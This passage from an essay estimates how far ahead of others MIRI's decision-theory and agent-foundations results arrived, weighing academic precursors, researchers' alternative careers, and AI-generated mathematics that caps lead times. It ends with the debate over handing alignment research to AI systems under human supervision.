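Philosophers already had many of these ideas. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case that shows why this can help. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever. Each piece is worth as much to her as its size, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could commit herself to a plan, she would stop after some finite number of pieces.

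Meacham also described a *cohesive* decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that its initial beliefs favored. This is very close to the updateless part of Dai's theory. The journal received Meacham's paper in 2008, a year before Dai's post, so the two probably reached the idea independently. In 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box.

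Several other people were also close to these ideas. *Timeline of decision theory* lists a March 2006 email in which Dai set out an early version of the updateless theory, and Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, published that May. It also lists a 2007 blog post about Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

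Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge Gauthier, Drescher, Dai, Meacham and Spohn, and describe their own contribution as one simple rule that works without special adjustments. Dai says no academic had previously combined the theory's two main parts, following the best initial plan and treating a choice as the output of a computation. Some philosophers reply that the combined theory was never precise enough to assess.

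The number of people who came close to this idea between 2006 and 2012 is the best evidence for Garrabrant's view that these questions are natural. But not all of them did so independently of Yudkowsky, since Dai recalled assuming that people should take both boxes until he read Yudkowsky's posts.

In the two extra cases, as in the original four, academics had a simpler or partial version first, and MIRI's circle produced one that was more general or combined more of the parts.

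### What the same people might have done in universities

Without MIRI, some of its researchers might have pursued the same ideas elsewhere, and the lead times already allow for that. For example, the low estimate for logical induction assumes that Demski and Garrabrant would have kept working on it. The lead times don't account for the discoveries MIRI's researchers would have made if they had worked on something else, which nobody has made in their place.

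That loss could be large even if their university papers had been ordinary. At Clancy's rate of 2% a year, an ordinary paper that went unwritten would stay missing for an average of about 16.6 of the next 20 years. Suppose a mathematician at MIRI produces an idea six years early, and the idea is worth 1 unit a year. That adds 6 units. At a university, the same person might have written three papers worth 0.1 units a year each, which would have added about 5 units over 20 years. The net gain from working at MIRI is then only about 1 unit.

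Nobody has measured these values. Open Philanthropy's low opinion of MIRI's output in 2016 suggests that its researchers might have produced more elsewhere. But universities would have pushed them toward questions that journals and hiring committees already valued, which other people were more likely to answer anyway.

Critch's career suggests that academic work and MIRI's questions were at least partly compatible. After working at MIRI, he published his version of Löb's theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 and wrote about cooperating programs with Russell and Michael Dennis in 2022. But both publications came after the 2014 paper had shown that the problem was worth pursuing. The other work these people could have done reduces the net benefit of MIRI's having employed them, but it does not change how early their ideas arrived.

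### What AI mathematics changes

Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

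This limits the lead time of a proof. If somebody would have posed a problem by October 2026, and an AI system could then have solved it, a proof from 2016 was at most about ten years early. None of the proofs below is very hard by the standards of late 2026, so this limit probably applies to all of them.

| Result | First public version | Longest lead for the proof | What somebody had to ask first |
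|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with itself | January 2014 | Nearly 13 years | What happens when programs look for proofs about each other? |
| Utility indifference fails some requirements | October 2014 | 12 years | What should a shutdown button have to do? |
| Quantilizers are optimal | September 2015 | 11 years | How much can an agent gain while limiting every possible hidden cost? |
| Logical inductors exist | September 2016 | 10 years | Can prices for mathematical statements withstand every efficient trader? |

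The ceiling doesn't change the estimates for corrigibility and quantilizers, which were already below it. The estimate for logical induction goes up to 12 years, and that upper end now makes sense only for the criterion, because once somebody has written the criterion down, an AI system can look for an algorithm that meets it and work out what follows. Garrabrant's main insight, that a single condition about gamblers would be enough, came before that step.

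In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell left open the question of what two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, do when they play each other. DupocBot is a FairBot that looks only for proofs below a certain length. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

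Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. In the formal system they chose, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs' proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, so the programs take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

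The argument takes only a few lines, but the question stayed open for four years. In a small field, even a fairly easy question can go unanswered for a long time, so a long delay is weaker evidence that an idea was hard to find.

The project's AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checkable code in about two months. People designed the definitions and theorem statements, and they did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research. Other groups may let AI choose the questions as well. That would also limit how long MIRI could be ahead of others in asking its questions, but the limit would start later and would apply only if somebody directed the AI toward the subject.

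### Should work that AI can do later count for less?

Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI safety as a whole in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman, running 1,200 times as fast, should solve it in less than a month. At that speed, 50 years of thinking takes about 15 days. On this view, human research deserves credit only for getting results sooner than AI could have.

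Dai objected that such AIs might be much better at technical problems than at philosophical ones. They would then advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Dai also doubted that people could supervise 50 years of work in a month.

Shulman proposed dividing the work into small tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. The AIs could check one another, and people could inspect random samples. Shulman acknowledged that the plan depended on how much early AIs would speed up safety work and on how well countries cooperated.

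Machine-checked proofs have since become common, so Shulman was right about part of the technical work. The corrigibility problem is closer to what worried Dai. Somebody had to decide that a safe machine should accept shutdown even when its goal is wrong, and no proof checker can verify that this is the right requirement.

The discount also applies to much more than agent foundations. OpenAI's alignment team made handing alignment research over to AI its main plan, and Anthropic adopted a similar plan for part of its work. A funder who discounts MIRI's work for this reason should also discount other alignment research that AI could take over.

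How much the discount matters depends on when an idea is useful. Suppose people would have taken 30 years to reach a 2016 idea independently, but AI would have supplied it in 2028. The lead time is then 12 years instead of 30. That lead is still valuable if people benefit from the idea the whole time. But if the idea becomes useful only when much more powerful AI exists, say in 2030, having it 12 years early is worth nothing in itself. It can still help if researchers use the time to find the idea's faults, build on it, or work out what to ask the AI systems next.
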